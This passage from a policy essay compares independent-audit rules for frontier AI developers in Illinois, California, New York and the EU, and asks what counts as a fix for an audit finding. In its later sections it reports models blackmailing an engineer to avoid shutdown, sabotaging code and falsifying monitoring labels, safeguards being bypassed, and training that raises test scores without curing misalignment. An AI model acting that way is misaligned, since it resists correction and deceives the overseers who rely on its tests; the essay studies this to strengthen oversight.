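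The Act still lets the company redact details when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text. But the company makes the redactions after the auditor has signed the report, so readers cannot learn from the signed report whether the redactions matter. The Act gives the auditor no explicit right to add a comment later, and the company may have imposed confidentiality terms that forbid one. A short auditor's note on the published version would solve this with little effort.

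The state may see no more of the report than the public does. The company sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and it may also redact the report when they ask for access to it. Another provision exempts any unredacted version they hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislators apparently expected the state to obtain one sometimes. The exemption also covers auditors' notes and working papers. BSI's study of TrueCrypt became public through a freedom of information request, and this provision prevents Illinois audits from being released that way.

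Only the attorney general can sue for violations. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is only 0.2% of that revenue. Companies may worry more about a public finding that they broke the law than about the penalty.

### California and New York: disclosure without an audit

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also summarise the risk assessments and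 the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The developer decides whether to use evaluators, which ones to use and what to show them. It could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. The evaluators have no right of access under these provisions, and the public gets the developer's summary rather than the evaluator's report.

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same requirements. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) gives the text that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the California law, it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". Both states allow redactions on the same grounds as Illinois, and developers must likewise describe and justify them.

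California and New York also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Without an auditor, someone else has to discover that a statement is false. An employee might, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law does not protect whistleblowers.

Legislators in both states have considered going further. In California, SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required third-party audits of developers' safety measures, according to a State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53. The draft of SB 53 that the committee analysed would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law left them out. A bill in the New York State Senate would add a "third party verifier" to check whether a developer complies with its own framework. The developer would hire the verifier, as in Illinois, but could not choose an affiliate.

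### The European Union: access and a deadline

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories promise to give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most advanced versions as part of monitoring it after release, including versions with minimal safety constraints, except where equivalently safe models are available. Developers still choose the evaluators, but they must publish their selection criteria.

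The code also addresses two concerns about relying on a developer for access. Signatories may not train their models on evaluators' prompts or the answers to them without explicit consent, which helps keep the tests valid. They also may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, mishandle sensitive data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow responsible disclosure rules.

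Those rules have to allow publication within 30 business days, unless a heightened systemic risk justifies a longer delay. OSTIF's notice lacked this kind of deadline, which would not have been hard for VeraCrypt to meet, since Quarkslab's report came out 26 working days after Idrassi received the first draft.

Signatories to the code also give the EU's AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks and send it a report on a model before release, while the public gets summaries when these are needed to reduce risks. In Illinois, a company may give state officials the same redacted audit report it gives the public. A regulator with the full text could check whether a redaction was justified.

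Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models by demanding information or access, or by having a model recalled. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can choose the auditor without involving the developer, as OSTIF did for VeraCrypt, and can demand the access that open-source auditors already have. None of the American laws gives a public body both powers. However, the Commission might not use its power to demand access, or might not publish what its experts find.

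The EU has also been working out who should count as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, sought experts for an online workshop planned for 15 July. The workshop would cover the independence and qualifications of evaluators whom developers engage under the code, but not of experts the Commission itself appoints.

Applicants needed either experience with high-quality evaluations or a record of leading work on AI governance. Some participants would therefore help write rules for themselves. This is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, but it is a reason for the Commission to also hear from people who rely on audits.

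| Law or code | Who picks the auditor | Access due | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, every year from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | A summary and the redacted report within 30 days |
| California SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | None specified | The developer's summary of its assessments and of evaluators' involvement |
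| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer, if it uses one | None specified | The same as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, using published criteria | Free access to the most advanced versions, including some with minimal safeguards | What evaluators choose to publish, normally within 30 business days |

### Room for a federal law

Members of Congress had made proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law. Illinois's Act already allows a developer to comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least as strict as the Act's.

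Those audits would have to cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks as well as its incident reporting. They would be closer to METR's work than the compliance audit that Illinois itself requires is. California has a similar provision, but its conditions concern incident reporting and the purpose of the federal rules, not audits. If Congress passed a law without an audit requirement, California could accept it as a substitute, but developers covered by the Illinois Act would still have to hire an auditor unless Congress overrode that Act.

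## What counts as a fix

IDRIX responded to most of Quarkslab's new findings by changing VeraCrypt's code, and anyone could read the changes. An AI developer can respond to a finding in more ways, some of which leave the original problem in place.

### Fixes in software

A fix is a change that removes the cause of a finding and can be inspected and retested by other people. When VeraCrypt dropped a cipher that was unsuitable for disks, anyone could compare the old and new code to see that the option was gone, then test whether they could still create an encrypted disk with it. A workaround is not a fix by this definition, even when it is the sensible choice, as Quarkslab thought it was for data that Windows copies to the disk.

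A patch that passes a test is easily mistaken for one that removes the cause of the flaw. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complex flaws in real software. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Few patches succeeded. The models often blocked only some of the known exploits, or added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. Newer models may do better. Human programmers write patches like this too, but a skilled reviewer can catch them by reading the code.

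### OSTIF's fix rates

OSTIF's audits in 2025 produced 231 findings with some effect on security. According to OSTIF's annual report, developers fixed all 16 critical or high findings, all 34 medium ones, and 80% of the 181 that were low or informational. That makes about 195 fixes, or 84%:

16 + 34 + (0.80 × 181) ≈ 195

However, OSTIF's web summary of the same year puts the share at over 98%. That would mean developers fixed at least 227 findings and left at most four open, but the annual report implies that about 36 were open. Neither document explains the difference. Developers may have fixed more findings between the two counts, or one figure may be wrong. The lower figure seems safer because the annual report breaks it down by severity.

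According to both documents, developers fixed every finding of medium severity or above. VeraCrypt did worse in 2016, when the AES timing issue, rated High, stayed open. One likely reason for the difference is that OSTIF's programme pays for more than the audit. Its listed costs include fixes and "fix resolution".

### More findings than repairs

Finding flaws has become much easier since then. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws with its Mythos model. Partner companies use the model to search their own software, and Anthropic searches open-source projects and reports what it finds to the people who maintain them.

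On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models produced a candidate flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| A maintainer received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainer responded | 3,635 |
| The maintainer released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a count of 217, much lower than Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's figure includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied. It also notes that VulnCheck sells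 vulnerability data, and that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger in November than in September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard in September, and that number rose by 208 over about the same period. VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also too harsh, since nobody had told maintainers about most of them. But even Anthropic's figures show far more flaws found than fixed.

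Some of the reported flaws need no repair. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He reviewed 34 and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six had low severity. Maintainers also tend to rate findings as less severe than Claude does. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, and maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers have to spend time on false reports before rejecting them, which leaves less time for real flaws.

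Large companies seem to be coping better. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Such companies can pay people to write patches, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

Despite the backlog, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before publication from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity findings and 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that the old period assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, and it thinks neither is still true.

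The second half of the argument is stronger than the first. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same flaws. But Mierczuk and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that AI can safely speed up repairs that much, and a maintainer in a hurry is more likely to accept a patch that merely passes the tests. Idrassi took 38 days to get from Quarkslab's first draft to version 1.19 and would have missed a 30-day deadline. Anthropic promises, though, to send a patch with its reports where possible and to agree on a different timetable for flaws that nobody can fix quickly.

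A fund for AI audits could run into the same trouble if it used automated auditors and paid only for finding problems.

### Five answers to a finding about an AI developer

Some findings about AI products have ordinary software fixes. In 2025 CAISI found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. CAISI's attack combined conventional security flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problems within one business day. This resembles the VeraCrypt case about as much as any fix to a closed AI product has, although outsiders cannot read the repaired code.

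Other findings concern the model, the company or its claims, and a developer can respond to them in at least five ways.

**Retraining the model** is the only one of the five fixes that might remove a fault in the model itself. In 2025 Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 during training and found, among other problems, that it sometimes took harmful actions in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed the training of its later models in response. Anthropic did the audit itself, so this is not an example of a developer retraining a model because outsiders told it to.

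Adding a safeguard can fix a weakness in a model's safeguards, but it does not change what the model itself can do. CAISI and the AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on Claude models and found a general way around them. According to the news site CyberScoop, the weakness was so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole system of safeguards instead of patching it. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the two institutes tested several versions of the safeguards, so they could check later versions for the problems they had found.

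A test done after release can still find problems, but by then people are already using the model. Anthropic said in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that both institutes had access to its systems at various stages of development. A year later, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, it did not give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

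Some fixes change a company's practice. OpenAI, for example, widened the monitoring of its own AI systems after an outside review in 2026. Outsiders can confirm such a change only by going back into the company, and the company could later drop the practice without anyone outside noticing.

**Correcting the report.** Anthropic revised its sabotage reports in response to METR's drafts. If an audit finds that a claim goes beyond the evidence, a more modest claim is a complete fix, and the public can check it by reading the new text. But changing the claim doesn't reduce the danger. IDRIX could have answered the finding about VeraCrypt's self-test by rewording the message, but it dealt with the untested ciphers instead.

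**Delaying the release.** In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Those tests were internal, and no outside audit is known to have led a developer to hold back a model. A delay protects customers while it lasts, but it doesn't prevent harm from a model that the company keeps using internally. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether OpenAI had removed the cause of the problem or found that the new model didn't have it.

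What counts as a fix depends on the finding. Anthropic could answer METR's criticism of its staff survey with better evidence, but not by retraining Claude. Rewriting a report would not fix a model that blackmails people in tests.

### Why retesting is harder

A model may behave badly even when no line of code is faulty, as Ada Logics found with the application that read untrusted documents. To check a fix, an auditor therefore has to run the model again and count failures.

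Confirming a fix takes many runs if failures are rare. A retrained model that still misbehaves in 1% of runs would get through 300 independent runs without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An auditor therefore needs roughly 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to be as confident that it is below one in 10,000. The result applies only to situations like those tested.

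Kutasov and colleagues showed how much that limitation matters. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and found an average of 22%. They then gave copies of the model different extra training and retested them. Amounts of training text are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

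| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with responses that resisted the temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reasoned about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and the model gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

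The last two methods did equally well on the tests. But Kutasov and colleagues also had an automated auditor examine the models in a much wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in those situations. The model trained to give advice did better than the others, although its training was much less like the tests.

A developer could use the first kind of training in good faith, see the score fall from 22% to 1%, and report the problem as fixed. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. It is like a software patch that passes the tests without fixing the root cause, except that nobody can check whether the cause remains by reading the model's weights.

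Something similar happened with Anthropic's released models. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on dilemmas resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader training. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on these tests, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weak evidence of a general improvement, because its training included similar dilemmas.

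Anthropic published the original tests in 2025, so later models may have read about them during training, which would also make their scores less reliable. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on models whose initial training came before publication.

Their study covers only the smaller classes of model from a single company, which was judging its own work. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports that caution. It found that training on specially written documents did not protect models against the wider misalignment that can follow from such cheating. Still, the finding that one of Anthropic's own remedies had mostly improved a score is more believable because the company had little to gain by publishing it.

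Further training might also undo a repair to a model, whereas a cipher that VeraCrypt's developers have deleted stays deleted unless somebody puts it back. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the improvement from documents about Claude's principles lasted through a later stage of training, but that stage was aimed at making the model harmless. In separate work on using AI agents to correct alignment failures, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not tested whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks. A developer that trains a repaired model to write better software therefore cannot assume that the repair survived.

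New kinds of misbehaviour can also appear after a developer has dealt with the old ones. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AI systems.

### Would private tests solve this?

One response is for auditors to keep some tests private, as CAISI does with PortBench, so that developers cannot train on them. Kutasov and colleagues' study supports this, because the separate audit revealed that the repair was narrow.

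But the same study shows that keeping the test questions secret is not enough. Anthropic's researchers trained the models on tens of thousands of new dilemmas that were similar in structure to the test questions, and the score still fell to about 1%. If an auditor had kept the questions secret but told Anthropic that the model blackmails people when it faces shutdown, Anthropic could have written its own examples and achieved the same misleading improvement. The private tests therefore have to cover different kinds of situations from the ones in the finding.

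A developer needs details to find the cause of a problem, so an auditor who withholds too much makes an honest repair harder. The auditor could give the developer full examples of the failure but keep back tests of related failures for checking the repair. For blackmail, these tests might check whether the model deceives a customer or hides its mistakes when nothing threatens to shut it down. The auditor would have to choose the tests before seeing the repaired model, because otherwise it could pick the ones that gave the result it wanted.

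Private tests also become less useful after they are used, because running them on a closed model may reveal them to the developer. The auditor would then need a new set for each retest, and results from different sets are harder to compare.

Outsiders also cannot check private tests for flaws like those that inflated METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4. An auditor could partly solve this problem by adapting how Anthropic handles software flaws. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before revealing the details. The auditor could publish a fingerprint of its private tests before a retest and release the tests after retiring them. Readers would have to wait to judge the tests, but they would know that the auditor had not rewritten them to suit the result.

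Private tests can fail if a model recognises them, but they are still worth having, and they would make "fixed" a stronger claim in an audit report. An auditor could use the word only when the developer had changed what the finding was about and the new version had passed private tests of a different kind. If a safeguard or delayed release limited the harm without removing the cause, the finding could count as "contained". If the developer made its claim more modest, the finding could count as "corrected". When Anthropic withdraws an entry from its ledger of software flaws, the entry stays visible, with the date and, where recorded, the reason. A public list of findings about AI developers could work the same way, and a finding would go back from "fixed" to open if a later version of the model failed.
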